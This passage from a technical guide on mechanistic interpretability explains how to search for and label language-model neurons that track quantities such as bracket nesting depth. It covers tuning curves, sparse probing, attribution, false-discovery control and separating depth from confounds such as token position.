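| Neuron | Mean at depth 0 | Mean at depth 1 | Mean at depth 2 | Score | Linear correlation with depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| B | 0.33 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.80 | −0.02 |
| A | 0 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
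| D | 0 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.20 | 0.44 |

Neuron A has a monotonic curve, meaning one that only rises or only falls. Here it rises, so the activation gives a rough reading of the depth. B has a peaked curve and singles out depth 1. C is an on/off neuron that is active anywhere inside brackets, with the same mean at depths 1 and 2. C still ranks first because the score measures how well the depth predicts the activation. A high score doesn't show that the activation identifies the depth, so the curves still need checking after the ranking.

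D is active only on opening brackets. Its mean activation rises steadily with depth because opening brackets are more common among the deeper tokens of this line, so on a plot of the means alone it would look like a weaker version of A. D's score is low because its activation is 0 on some tokens and 3 on others at the same depth. Shuffled labels would also score 0.20 here on average, since the average for $g$ different values and $N$ tokens is $(g-1)/(N-1)$, or 2/10. In a sample of a million tokens, the chance level would be close to zero, and D's score might be small but still above chance.

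Ranking by linear correlation, a more obvious choice, would have put the peaked neuron last, below the bracket detector. Linear ranking also misses peaked neurons in real models. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, recorded MLP neurons in 17 open models of 0.6 to 72 billion parameters while the models read "The number is *n*" for every *n* from 1 to 40. This quantity is named in the prompt rather than counted, but the selection problem is the same. None of the top 30 neurons by linear correlation had a peaked curve in any model. When neurons were ranked by how well a quadratic curve predicted their activations at numbers left out of the fit, up to 43% of the top 30 were peaked, depending on the model. Most of the Qwen models still had none in their top 30, though every model had some further down.

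A quadratic curve has a single peak or trough, so it would miss a neuron that responds to two separate ranges. The variance score assumes no particular shape, but it needs enough tokens at every value to estimate each mean. When there are many values, smoothness is a useful second criterion, since a neuron that follows a character count should respond similarly at 41 and 42. Gurnee and colleagues used both criteria to select the ten learned features for the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the same screen works for neurons.

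### Sparse probing

Depth may be easier to read from several neurons together than from one neuron's tuning curve. Sparse probing, which Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues developed for language models in 2023, restricts a linear probe to at most $k$ neurons and measures how well it predicts the label. One layer of Pythia-1B has 8,192 neurons, which makes about 92 billion possible sets of three. That is too many to test each one, so in practice researchers rank the neurons with a fast score and fit the probe to the top ones.

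The study covered seven Pythia models and more than 100 yes/no features, such as whether a text is in French. None of them was a running quantity, but the methods carry over if a regression replaces the classifier. In each layer, the researchers usually kept the 1,024 neurons whose mean activation differed most between the two classes, and then compared several ways of choosing up to eight. They scored the probes by F1, which is 1 only if a probe finds every positive example and raises no false alarms. These are averages on held-out data:

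| How the neurons were chosen | $k=1$ | $k=8$ | Seconds per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.573 | 0.755 | 0.26 |
| Largest difference in means | 0.832 | 0.890 | 0.29 |
| Search for the best set | 0.831 | 0.902 | 53 |

The simple ranking did almost as well as the search and took a tiny fraction of the computation. Eight randomly chosen neurons reached 0.755, so a probe's score is hard to interpret without a random baseline at the same $k$.

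In the small example, the best single neuron for predicting depth is A, with an $R^2$ of 0.78 on the eleven tokens, and the best pair is A and C, with 0.88. Neuron B is useless alone, but adding it to C raises the $R^2$ from 0.63 to 0.79, because C separates tokens inside the brackets from those outside and B separates depth 1 from depth 2. Ranking single neurons by linear correlation would have excluded B from the probe.

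A probe with $k=1$ tests whether one neuron is enough. To choose a larger $k$, Gurnee and colleagues started with 256 neurons and repeatedly dropped those with the smallest coefficients, refitting each time. A good $k$ is roughly the value at which the held-out score stops improving. If one neuron predicts the quantity badly and ten predict it well, the neurons might also respond to unrelated things, or each might cover a different part of the range. The probe can't distinguish these cases. It may also leave out an important neuron that duplicates one already chosen. Removing the chosen neurons and running the search again can reveal such duplicates.

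The held-out data must consist of whole files. Neighbouring tokens tend to share their depth and subject matter, so a random split of tokens would put near-copies of the training examples in the test set. *Refit the Probe* assigns 80% of its sequences to training and 20% to testing before separating them into tokens. Splitting by file doesn't help with examples that are missing from the whole dataset. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues found a neuron that identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, yet titles made up less than half of its activations in running text. The rest were section headings, which were rare among the randomly chosen negative examples.

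### Searching by effect on the output

A neuron can follow depth perfectly and have no influence on what the model predicts. Attribution starts from the other end, with a prediction, and estimates how much each neuron contributed to it. Suppose two prompts have the same number of tokens, one with a nested list and the other with a flat one. Let $m$ be the model's raw score for `]]` minus its raw score for `]`. For a neuron with activation $a_n$ on the nested prompt and $a_n'$ on the flat one, a simple estimate is

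$$\text{attribution}_n = (a_n - a_n')\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_n}.$$

If a neuron's activation is 2.0 on the nested prompt and 0.5 on the flat one, and the gradient is 0.4, its estimated contribution to the difference in scores is (2.0 − 0.5) × 0.4 = 0.6. One backward pass through the model, the calculation also used in training, gives the gradients for all the neurons. Testing the neurons one by one would take hundreds of thousands of runs.

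Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, applied this kind of search to subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. In one of their pairs, "The parents" should lead to "are" and "The parent" to "is". They used four sentence patterns, ranked the neurons on 300 pairs for each and tested the ranking on 40 others. In the test they kept the $k$ neurons with the highest attribution and set all the other MLP neurons to their average activations. If $m(C)$ is the score difference with only the chosen neurons working normally, $m(M)$ the difference in the full model and $m(\varnothing)$ the difference with every MLP neuron at its average, the result is

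$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}.$$

A value of 1 means that the chosen neurons preserve the whole preference for the right verb. A second measure, completeness, tests whether the preference disappears when the chosen neurons are replaced instead.

About 100 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough to control its choice, and about 200 gave nearly perfect results on both measures. The counts of 100 and 200 include the same neuron separately at each token position, so the number of distinct neurons may be smaller. The attention heads also kept working throughout, so the neurons don't fully explain how the model gets the verb right.

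Two choices made the circuits this small. The first was to attribute to the neurons' activations instead of the coordinates of the MLP's output, which earlier studies had used as "neurons" and which needed circuits about 100 times larger. The second was to use a better gradient. An ordinary gradient is accurate only for small changes, and a common remedy is to average it over several steps between the two activations, which took ten backward passes here. Arora and colleagues used RelP, which freezes the attention weights, the normalisation and part of each neuron's gate at their current values and needs only one backward pass. With RelP, circuits of neurons were about as small as circuits of learned features. Activations also had an advantage over outputs in two Gemma 2 models.

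Agreement depends on whether the subject is singular or plural, not on a count, so these numbers don't predict how many neurons would be enough for list depth. They do weaken an old reason for not searching among neurons, the belief that a model's computation is spread too thinly across them. A high attribution doesn't show what a neuron responds to. Neurons that only pass on a depth signal computed earlier, like the 48 late ones in the weight-sparse model, could well rank high.

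Searching for neurons by activity and by effect can lead to different conclusions. Wu and colleagues looked for MLP neurons specific to Chinese or English and tested them by ablation. When they ranked neurons by gradient times activation, the Chinese neurons passed the ablation test in all 17 models, but the English neurons passed in only 5. They also tried ranking by the difference in activation between the languages on 9 of the models, and the Chinese and English neurons each passed in 7.

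A third kind of search compares neurons' output vectors with a direction or subspace, and needs no activations once that direction or subspace is known. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) measures how much of each neuron's output vector lies in a subspace that holds the result of an addition in Llama-3.1-8B. In layer 18, 28 MLP neurons passed a threshold chosen by eye, and they accounted for most of the important computation in that layer's MLP. The model still made errors on larger numbers when only those 28 neurons were active in that MLP, so the list was probably incomplete.

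For an unfamiliar model, tuning curves are the best place to start, because they take little compute and show the shape of each neuron's response. Sparse probing is better for finding out whether a handful of neurons is enough to predict the quantity. Attribution is better when there is a definite behaviour to explain and good pairs of prompts to compare, but it can miss neurons that matter only for other tasks. The methods also combine well. Drawing depth tuning curves for the 200 neurons with the highest attribution is far less work than testing the effect of every neuron with a promising curve.

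### False hits

A search through this many neurons will find some that match by chance. If $M$ neurons have nothing to do with depth and each test has a 5% false-positive rate, we expect $0.05M$ false positives. *Inferring Active Neural Circuits Using Diffusion Scores* (2026) calculates about 316 for the 6,320 possible connections among 80 biological neurons. The same rate would give about 614 for the 12,288 MLP neurons in Pythia-70M and about 26,000 for the 524,288 in Pythia-6.9B.

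The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For Pythia-6.9B, 0.05 becomes about 0.0000001, which keeps the chance of even one false hit below 5% but discards many real ones. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false hits on the list instead. It sorts the $p$-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that satisfies

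$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{i}{M}\,\alpha,$$

and accepts everything up to that point. With $\alpha = 0.1$, about a tenth of the accepted neurons may be false. Neurons in one model are correlated with each other, and a version that allows for any kind of dependence, due to Benjamini and Yekutieli, also divides the threshold by $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/M$. For Pythia-6.9B this makes it nearly 14 times stricter.

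Particle physicists face the same choice when they scan thousands of channels for new particles. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (2026) recommends limiting the share of false hits during screening and using the stricter kind of threshold for follow-up tests that support a claim. This approach also suits neuron searches, because a false candidate adds only some extra work if a proper test comes later. In interpretability, *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) controls the share of false hits among learned features and lists 129 discoveries, of which at most 10% should be false. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) warns that intervals look too good when researchers scan many components and report only the best one, and suggests dividing the error allowance among all the components scanned.

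These corrections assume valid $p$-values, and tokens from the same file are not independent observations. A test that treats a million tokens as a million samples will find almost every neuron significant. One solution is to build the comparison by shuffling. Swapping whole label sequences between chunks of equal length keeps the slow rise and fall of depth but breaks its connection to the text. If $B$ shuffles produce scores $T_b$ and the real score is $T$, then

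$$p = \frac{1+\#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B+1}.$$

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which recommends this formula, points out that $p$ cannot be smaller than $1/(B+1)$. Reaching the Bonferroni threshold for Pythia-6.9B would therefore take more than ten million shuffles. Recording only the highest score among all the neurons in each shuffle takes much less computation. A neuron whose real score beats the highest score from each of 99 shuffles has a $p$-value of 0.01 for the whole search.

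The paper's title refers to a brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. For language models, the equivalent of the salmon is a network with random weights. In an untrained BERT, a small language model from 2018, an uncorrected search found directions that correlated with whether film reviews were positive. Correcting for multiple tests removes such weak hits, but other false findings remain. Probes on the trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on 100 untrained copies at any layer.

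An untrained copy of the model is an especially strong baseline for a running count. Its attention scores usually start near zero, so its heads average almost evenly over the tokens they attend to, and some of its neurons should track depth slightly. The useful measurement is how much better the trained model's neurons track depth.

Picking the highest-scoring neurons also exaggerates their scores. Suppose none of the 524,288 neurons is related to depth, their noise is independent, and the data amount to 400 independent samples. The best neuron will still have a correlation with depth of about 0.24, which will fall to around zero on new files. Real effects also shrink on new data. Wu and colleagues picked the MLP neurons in one model that were most selective for particular concepts. These neurons separated those concepts from other text by about 6 standard deviations on the data used to pick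 them, but by only about 2 on new data.

The simplest protection is to divide the files into three sets before looking at any activations. The first set produces the ranked list. The second is used for every choice that could be tuned to improve the result, such as $k$, the bins of the tuning curve and the cut-off for candidates. The third is used once, to test the neurons that remain. If 20 remain, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.0025, which a real effect can reach with a modest amount of data. Each neuron's score and the shape of its tuning curve should also stay similar in the third set. A neuron that tracks position in the file can still pass these tests, because depth may rise with position in the same way in all three sets.

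## Writing a label for a candidate neuron

Each neuron left at the end of a search has a score, a tuning curve and an index number. Researchers then write a label that states what makes it active. A few words are enough for a neuron that is active on French text. A neuron that tracks a running quantity is harder to describe, and the usual methods tend to produce a plausible label that leaves out the quantity.

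### Reading the strongest examples

The simplest method is to run the model over a large collection of text, sort the tokens by the neuron's activation and read the passages around the highest ones. In the Python line `a = [[1], [2]]`, the made-up neuron A, whose activation rises with depth, activates most at the tokens `1` and `2`. Someone who read only these two examples would probably write "numbers in lists", because the tokens at depth 1 have lower activations and are left out, so the reader can't see the activation rise with depth. For neuron B, which activates most at depth 1, the top tokens are `]` and `,`, and the label might be "punctuation in lists".

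The choice of text matters too. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied individual coordinates of the last layer's output vector, which they called neurons but which are residual channels. In a set of Quora questions, the sentences that activated channel 221 most were questions about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they opened with a date and described historical events. In novels, they described someone taking an object out of a coat or a briefcase.

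Two annotators judged sets of ten sentences without knowing which sets were top examples and which were random. Both saw a pattern in 80% of the sets of top examples from channels and in 14% of the sets of random sentences. Across four datasets, the average channel showed 2.5 different patterns. For top examples from random directions in the same space, the rate was 82%, so a clear theme among the top examples is weak evidence that a unit has a single meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to the datasets, which fill separate regions of BERT's vector space. Neighbouring sentences in that space tend to be alike, so the most extreme sentences in almost any direction share a theme.

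MLP neurons may behave differently because the nonlinearity acts on each one separately, but reading examples from several datasets is still an easy precaution. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) found a similar problem with learned features. The labels were largely accurate on the top examples, but some features were inactive when the same sentence was written in another script.

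### Explanations from a language model

In 2023, OpenAI gave the job of reading the examples to a language model. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, labelled all 307,200 MLP neurons of GPT-2 XL. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), GPT-4 wrote each explanation from five top-activating excerpts of 64 tokens. It then received only the explanation and some new text, and predicted the neuron's activation at every token. The score is the correlation between the predictions $\hat a_t$ and the real activations $a_t$:

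$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t(\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})^2}} .$$

More than 1,000 neurons, about 0.3% of the total, had explanations that scored at least 0.8, but OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority scored poorly. It also gave a counting example of what such explanations leave out. A neuron that is active on periods might prepare the model to capitalise the next word, or it might be "incrementing a sentence counter". (An attention head would have to do the adding.)

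The score also gives little credit for getting a quantity right. Suppose the test text consists of the Python line and 99 tokens of prose on which neuron A is inactive. Three labels for it would score as follows:

| Label | Predicted activation | Score on the Python line alone | Score with the prose added |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Python code" | 1 on all code | undefined, since the prediction never varies | 0.73 |
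| "Tokens inside brackets" | 1 wherever depth is above 0 | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| "Nesting depth" | the depth | 0.88 | 0.95 |

"Python code" reaches 0.73 merely by separating code from prose, and the gap between the other two labels shrinks by more than half.

Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, splits the score into two parts:

$$r = \sqrt{(1-B)(1-\hat B)}\; r_{\text{within}} + \sqrt{B \hat B}\; r_{\text{between}} .$$

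Here $r_{\text{within}}$ is the correlation within passages, computed after subtracting each passage's mean, and $r_{\text{between}}$ is the correlation between the passage means. $B$ is the share of the real activations' variance that lies between passages, and $\hat B$ is the same share for the predictions. For "tokens inside brackets", the second term accounts for 0.61 of the 0.87. A running quantity changes within a passage, so $r_{\text{within}}$ is more useful for judging its label.

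On 400 of OpenAI's neurons, GPT-4's predictions scored only 0.160 on average. Chen calculated that predictions based on each passage's true mean activation, with no information about individual tokens, would have scored 0.288.

Two newer scores, detection and fuzzing, use simpler questions. In detection, a language model judges whether a passage contains anything that fits the label. In fuzzing, it judges whether marked tokens fit the label. With yes/no answers, neither score can distinguish "tokens inside brackets" from "nesting depth above 0", because both labels pick out the same tokens. Chen also found a weakness in stored fuzzing tests of learned features from GPT-2 small: non-matching passages usually had more marks than matching ones. A rule based only on the number of marks reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models doing the scoring. Chen did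 not find that this changes which features score best.

A single score is also unstable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) repeatedly scored learned features in two models, drawing new random examples each time. When they scored by correlation or detection, the ten best-explained features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as chance would predict, or less.

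*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao et al., 2026) improved the scores for MLP neurons by giving each neuron several explanations and revising them in up to five rounds. Average correlations ranged from 0.39 to 0.66 across layers of three open models, about 0.05 to 0.10 higher than without revision. These figures aren't comparable with GPT-4's 0.160, because they come from the most frequently active neurons in each layer and a different scoring model. Splitting the explanation also risks missing a running quantity. A neuron that tracks nesting depth in Python lists, JSON files and function calls could get a separate label for each, with no label mentioning nesting depth.

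### Agents that test their own labels

Other systems let a language model design experiments. In *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the agent starts with ten top-activating examples of a learned feature and four rival explanations. For each explanation, it writes a text that should activate the feature, runs the text through the model and measures the activation. It then accepts, rejects or revises the explanation, or tries another text. The public label for one feature described negative contractions ending in "n't". Texts with "won't" and "don't" produced no activation, so the agent narrowed the label to "can't".

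Text written from SAGE's labels activated the features more reliably than text written from the labels on Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features and neurons. In layer 23 of GPT-OSS-20B, the success rate was 0.67 with SAGE's labels and 0.12 with Neuronpedia's. SAGE's labels improved predictions of activations on existing text by less, and in one layer they brought no improvement.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, add controls by having an agent write 12 prompts that should activate the unit and 12 similar ones that should not. Revised labels beat the first attempt for 64% to 83% of learned features, depending on the language model behind the agent. They also tried the method on MLP neurons in one of the weight-sparse models, where labels for 14 neurons had a mean accuracy of 75% on test prompts. The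 categories were kinds of Python syntax, such as imports and function calls, and those that depended more on context were harder. They estimate that each feature costs less than $0.13 even with GPT-5.4, so testing 20 candidates would cost under $3.

These agents mostly look for strong activations, which works for units that are simply on or off. Neuron B would be strongly active inside `[1, 2]`, so an agent testing the label "brackets" could accept that label without trying a more deeply nested list. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's search step also reduces each prompt to a single number, such as the mean activation over its last few tokens, which hides any rise and fall within the prompt. The agent in *From Input to Output* (2026) can try every token in the vocabulary after the word "The", but that text is too short to show whether a neuron is counting.

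An agent that programs its own measurements has a better chance of labeling the neuron correctly. The agent in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) writes and runs Python code to observe a model component, then tests its hypothesis with a controlled intervention. It could generate lists at every nesting depth and plot a tuning curve, but only if depth were among its hypotheses.

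### Where the count gets lost

When Gurnee and colleagues began studying line breaks in Claude 3.5 Haiku, they saw dozens of learned features that seemed vaguely about newlines. Reading the activating examples did not show how the features differed. They then stripped the newlines from ordinary prose and wrapped it again at widths from 15 to 150 characters, so they knew the exact character count and line width at every token. When they tested the features on this text, they found that some tracked the number of characters so far in the line, while others tracked the line width or the distance to the end of the line. The researchers suspect that better automatic labels, produced with the help of agents, would have sped up the work.

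Public labels for open models have the same problem. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and ranked learned features by how much their mean activation varied with position in the line. One feature in Llama-3.1-8B peaked about 62 characters after the newline, and one in Gemma-2-9B peaked at about 69. The automatic labels for such features were often plausible but missed their role in tracking position. The paper doesn't report how often this happened, and some of the labels may correctly describe what a feature does in other text.

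Short excerpts are a likely cause. For the GPT-2 small features that Chen studied, Neuronpedia stores excerpts of 17 tokens, and 91.3% of the activating excerpts peak on the ninth token. A reader therefore usually sees only eight tokens before the peak, or about 32 characters at four characters per token. If a feature peaks 62 characters after a newline, the newline is about 15 tokens back and falls outside the excerpt. The reader sees only unrelated words from the middle of unrelated sentences.

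Some newer excerpts have 127 tokens, enough to include the newline, but the reader would still have to count the characters. For nesting depth, even 127 tokens may be too few, because the outermost bracket of a data file can be thousands of tokens back. Running the model on the excerpt alone also restarts the count where the excerpt begins.

Some prompts also discourage a full answer. *ADAG* (2026) asks the explaining model to describe a neuron's effect on the next token in "as few words as possible", which leaves little room for a range or the shape of a curve.

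A correct label can score badly if the language model that judges it can't count. *Automated Feature Labeling with Token-Space Gradient Descent* (2025) reports a similar failure, in which the method missed the right label for palindromes because the judging model couldn't recognise them. For running quantities, the program that labelled the tokens for the search can predict the activations instead of the language model. It gives the exact depth or character count at each token, and the tuning curve converts that value into an expected activation.

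### The form of a good label

"Deeply nested Python lists" is a typical poor label for neuron A. It may describe the top examples accurately, but it doesn't predict what happens at depth 1, in a dictionary or after a stray bracket. With invented measurements, a better version could look like this:

| Part | Entry for neuron A |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Nesting depth in Python, counting `(`, `[` and `{` but not brackets inside strings |
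| Range | Tested at depths 0 to 6; distinguishes depths 0 to 4 |
| Shape | Rises: mean activation 0, 1.0, 2.5, 3.6 and 4.1 at depths 0 to 4, then flat |
| Tested on | 400 Python files not used in the search, and 700 generated lists, 100 at each depth; correlation within files 0.81 |
| Known exceptions | Counts unmatched brackets in comments; activation about half as high in lists of more than 200 tokens; not tested on other languages |

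The entry for the quantity has to be precise enough for someone else to write the labelling program. The entry for the range should list the depths tested separately from the depths that the neuron's activation distinguishes. In this example, an activation of 4.1 could correspond to any depth from 4 to 6.

Raw activations can be hard to compare across tokens. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) standardises each neuron's activation using its mean and spread for the same class of token, such as keywords or symbols, in the same fifth of the prompt. Also reporting the curve in this form would show whether an activation of 2.5 is unusual for a comma.

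The test text limits what the label can claim. T-Tech wrapped every line at 150 characters, so a feature that peaks 62 characters after the newline also peaks about 88 characters before the limit, and the data can't show which distance matters. Gurnee and colleagues varied the width, which revealed differences among three features that were all active at about 20 to 45 characters. One responded at every line width, another preferred long lines, and the third preferred positions close to the limit. A label for the second or third that said only "20 to 45 characters since the last newline" would be incomplete.

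The label "follows nesting depth" fits this evidence better than "counts brackets", because the neuron might respond to something else that rises with depth, such as indentation. Ruling that out requires text in which depth and indentation vary separately.

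## Separating the count from quantities that rise with it

Indentation is only one of many quantities that rise with nesting depth in Python. A neuron that closely tracks any of them will also correlate with depth, so a search by correlation will find it. In the line `a = [[1], [2]]`, a unit that is active anywhere inside a bracket, with no information about how many are open, has a correlation of 0.84 with depth. These are the usual confounds, with their correlations on that line:

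| Confound | Correlation with depth | Why the two are linked |
|---|---|---|
| Being inside any bracket | 0.84 | It is 0 at depth 0 and 1 at every other depth |
| Opening brackets so far, ignoring closing ones | 0.54 | Depth can rise only at an opening bracket |
| The current token being an opening bracket | 0.44 | The depth there is always at least 1 |
| Tokens since the last bracket | 0.35 | The list items `1` and `2` are at the deepest level |
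| Token position | 0.22 | A text starts at depth 0 and has to rise from there |

(The figure for tokens since the last bracket leaves out the first two tokens, which have no bracket before them.)

These correlations depend on the text. In a long file, the longest stretches without brackets are often outside all brackets, which would make the correlation between depth and tokens since the last bracket negative. Counts that never fall correlate much more strongly with position than depth does. If about every tenth token is an opening bracket, the number of openers at token $t$ is close to $t/10$, and a neuron that tracks position will track the count almost perfectly.

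### Neurons that track position

Such neurons exist. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2024), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, found MLP neurons whose activity depends mostly or entirely on the token's position, whatever the text is about. They studied OPT, a family of open models from 2022 with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT's neurons use $\max(0,\cdot)$, so each one is either active or exactly zero, and the researchers recorded only which of the two it was. The search used 2,048-token pieces of Wikipedia, mathematics problems and code. If $f_p$ is the share of texts in which a neuron is active at position $p$, and $f$ is its average over all $T$ positions, the mutual information between activity and position is

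$$I = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{p=1}^{T}\left[f_p \ln\frac{f_p}{f} + (1-f_p)\ln\frac{1-f_p}{1-f}\right].$$

This is zero for a neuron that is equally active at every position. It is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, for a neuron that is always active at half of the positions and never at the other half. Voita and colleagues kept every neuron with a value above 0.05.

Some of these neurons were active only before or only after a certain position. Others switched on and off repeatedly along the text. The second layer of the smallest model had ten of these switching neurons. Their active ranges were shifted so that together they covered every position and none was redundant. The larger models had no switching neurons and marked position less precisely.

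A neuron that tracks token position can easily be mistaken for one that tracks nesting depth. Suppose a data file opens a new level of nesting at tokens 1, 101, 201 and so on. A neuron that is active only at positions 201 to 300 then has a tuning curve that peaks perfectly at depth 3, and depth explains all of its variance. Real files are less regular, but most datasets consist of pieces that start at the beginning of a file or function, where depth is low, so depth still tends to rise with position.

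OPT adds a vector for each position to the token embedding, so its neurons have an obvious source of positional information. Many newer models use rotary encodings, which add nothing to the residual stream, but they may still have positional neurons. When Voita and colleagues trained a 125-million-parameter model with no positional encoding, it still developed neurons that marked whether a position was early or late, though none that switched repeatedly. They also note that *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) confirmed that positional neurons exist in other models. These results come from older models and don't show how common such neurons are today. Checking a current model takes little extra work, because the variance score used to search for depth neurons works just as well with position as the label. The score also suits gated neurons, whose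 activations are rarely exactly zero.

### Partial correlation

If a neuron correlates with both depth and position, partial correlation estimates how much of its link with depth is left after removing what position can explain. For activation $a$, count $q$ and position $p$, the formula is

$$r_{aq\cdot p} = \frac{r_{aq} - r_{ap}\,r_{qp}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{ap}^2)(1-r_{qp}^2)}} .$$

The product $r_{ap}\,r_{qp}$ in the numerator is the correlation with the count that we would expect if the neuron followed position alone. Take a neuron that correlates 0.85 with the count and 0.95 with position, in text where the count and position correlate 0.90:

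$$r_{aq\cdot p} = \frac{0.85 - 0.95 \times 0.90}{\sqrt{(1-0.9025)(1-0.81)}} = \frac{-0.005}{0.136} \approx -0.04 .$$

Position accounts for all of the 0.85 correlation between the neuron's activation and the count. Position alone explains 90.25% of the variance in activation, and adding the count to a linear model raises this by about 0.01 percentage points. Controlling for the count still leaves a partial correlation of 0.81 between activation and position, so this is a positional neuron.

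Controlling for other quantities can also greatly reduce a correlation in real data. Ji and colleagues tracked every attention head and whole MLP block in Pythia-1B during training. Their measures included how steeply the loss rises when a component's weights change and the effect of ablating the component. The median rank correlation between these two measures was 0.59. It fell to 0.15 after controlling for the model's overall loss, the size of the weights and the training step.

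Partial correlation is unstable when the confound and the count are very highly correlated. In the example, raising the neuron's correlation with the count from 0.85 to 0.88 would change the partial correlation from −0.04 to 0.18. A small error in the raw correlations can therefore reverse the conclusion. It is better to use text in which the count and position are less closely linked.

The formula also removes only linear relationships. In the five tokens `x [ [ ] ]`, the depth runs 0, 1, 2, 1, 0, which has zero linear correlation with position because it rises and falls symmetrically. A neuron that depends only on position, with activations 0, 1, 2, 1, 0 at positions 1 to 5 of every text, would therefore get a partial correlation of 1 with depth on this example. Subtracting the neuron's mean activation and the mean depth at each position, then correlating what remains, avoids this mistake.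 If every text has the same depth at each position, no variation in depth remains, which is the right result because such data can't separate depth from position.

The same subtraction works for the current token, even though the token is a category and so can't be linearly correlated with anything. Researchers can subtract the mean activation and mean depth for each kind of token, so that a comma at depth 4 is compared only with other commas.

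An experiment can't control for the number of openers and the number of closers together, because depth is the difference between them and can't vary once both are fixed. If one neuron counts openers and another counts closers, a probe can also predict depth perfectly by subtracting one count from the other, even though neither neuron tracks depth.

### Text in which the quantities part

Statistics can't recover a difference that the data don't contain, so it is worth writing text for the purpose. In the four texts below, each symbol is one token and `x` is a neutral token such as a name:

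| Text | Depth at the end | Opening brackets | Closing brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| `[ ] x x [ x` | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| `[ x x x [ x` | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| `[ ] [ ] [ x` | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| `[ x [ ] [ x` | 2 | 3 | 1 |

In all four texts, the final token is an `x` at position 6, inside a bracket and one token after the last bracket. A unit that responds only to these properties has the same activation at that token in every text. Replacing the `]` at the second token with `x` raises the depth by one without changing the number of openers, and replacing `x x` with `[ ]` adds an opener without changing the depth.

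If $a_1$ to $a_4$ are a neuron's activations at the end of the four texts, the average effects of one more level of depth and one more opener are

$$\text{depth effect} = \frac{(a_2-a_1)+(a_4-a_3)}{2}, \qquad \text{opener effect} = \frac{(a_3-a_1)+(a_4-a_2)}{2}.$$

A neuron with activations of 1.0, 1.9, 1.1 and 2.1 has a depth effect of 0.95 and an opener effect of 0.15, so it mostly follows depth. A neuron that only counts openers has a depth effect of 0 and an opener effect of 1. A neuron that loses a unit of activation at each closer has a depth effect of 1 and an opener effect of −1, so a depth effect alone does not show that a neuron tracks depth. The list-depth channel that Gao and colleagues traced in their sparse model averages opening brackets and ignores closing ones, so it should respond to the extra opener but not to the change in depth.

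These texts need some variation before the result means much. Putting 0, 50 or 500 tokens of bracket-free text in front varies position independently of depth, and adding neutral tokens at the end varies the number of tokens since the last bracket. Using several different neutral tokens is better than using one, because a neuron may respond to something particular about the replacement. The swapped text also has to be tokenised again, because two adjacent closing brackets often become a single token. For a character count, using lines of long words and lines of short words separates the number of characters since the newline from the number of tokens.

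Short artificial strings are unlike most of what a model has read. Researchers can instead pick matching examples from a larger collection, as *Refit the Probe* does for the type of bracket on top of the stack. It tests closing brackets that expose an opener from at least eight tokens earlier, in artificial strings with two types of bracket. Guessing would be right half the time. A probe given only the current token scored 0.496, and one given only the position scored 0.499, but one given only the count of each token so far scored 0.755. Without that last baseline, a similar score from a probe on a model's activations would have looked like good evidence that the model tracked the bracket type.

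Matching the examples on all token counts and on the last four tokens fixed this, bringing these baselines to exactly 0.500. On the matched examples, probes on the residual stream after the third of four layers reached 0.961 in transformers trained to predict the bracket type and 0.543 in transformers trained to predict depth. Depth can't be tested this way, because two texts with equal token counts have the same depth, but examples can still be matched on position, the current token and the number of openers.

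Another check is to test the probe on texts longer or deeper than those used to fit it. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* reports such a test on the residual stream of two-layer transformers. On unseen lengths and depths, the probe's predictions still correlated positively with the true depth, but their $R^2$ was negative, which means that predicting the average depth every time would have been more accurate. For example, if the true depths are 5, 7 and 9 and the probe predicts 1, 2 and 3, the correlation is 1 and the $R^2$ is about −8.6. A correlation on new text therefore supports a claim that a unit's value rises with depth, but not that it gives the depth.

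### Bracket depth in Gemma and Qwen

Bassi and Tomar (2026) ran into several of these problems in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*. They looked for bracket depth in three open models from 2024 and 2025 (Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B). Their 3,000 sequences were half real code and half artificial brackets, with depths from 0 to 10. They examined the residual stream and, in the Gemma models, learned features, but not MLP neurons.

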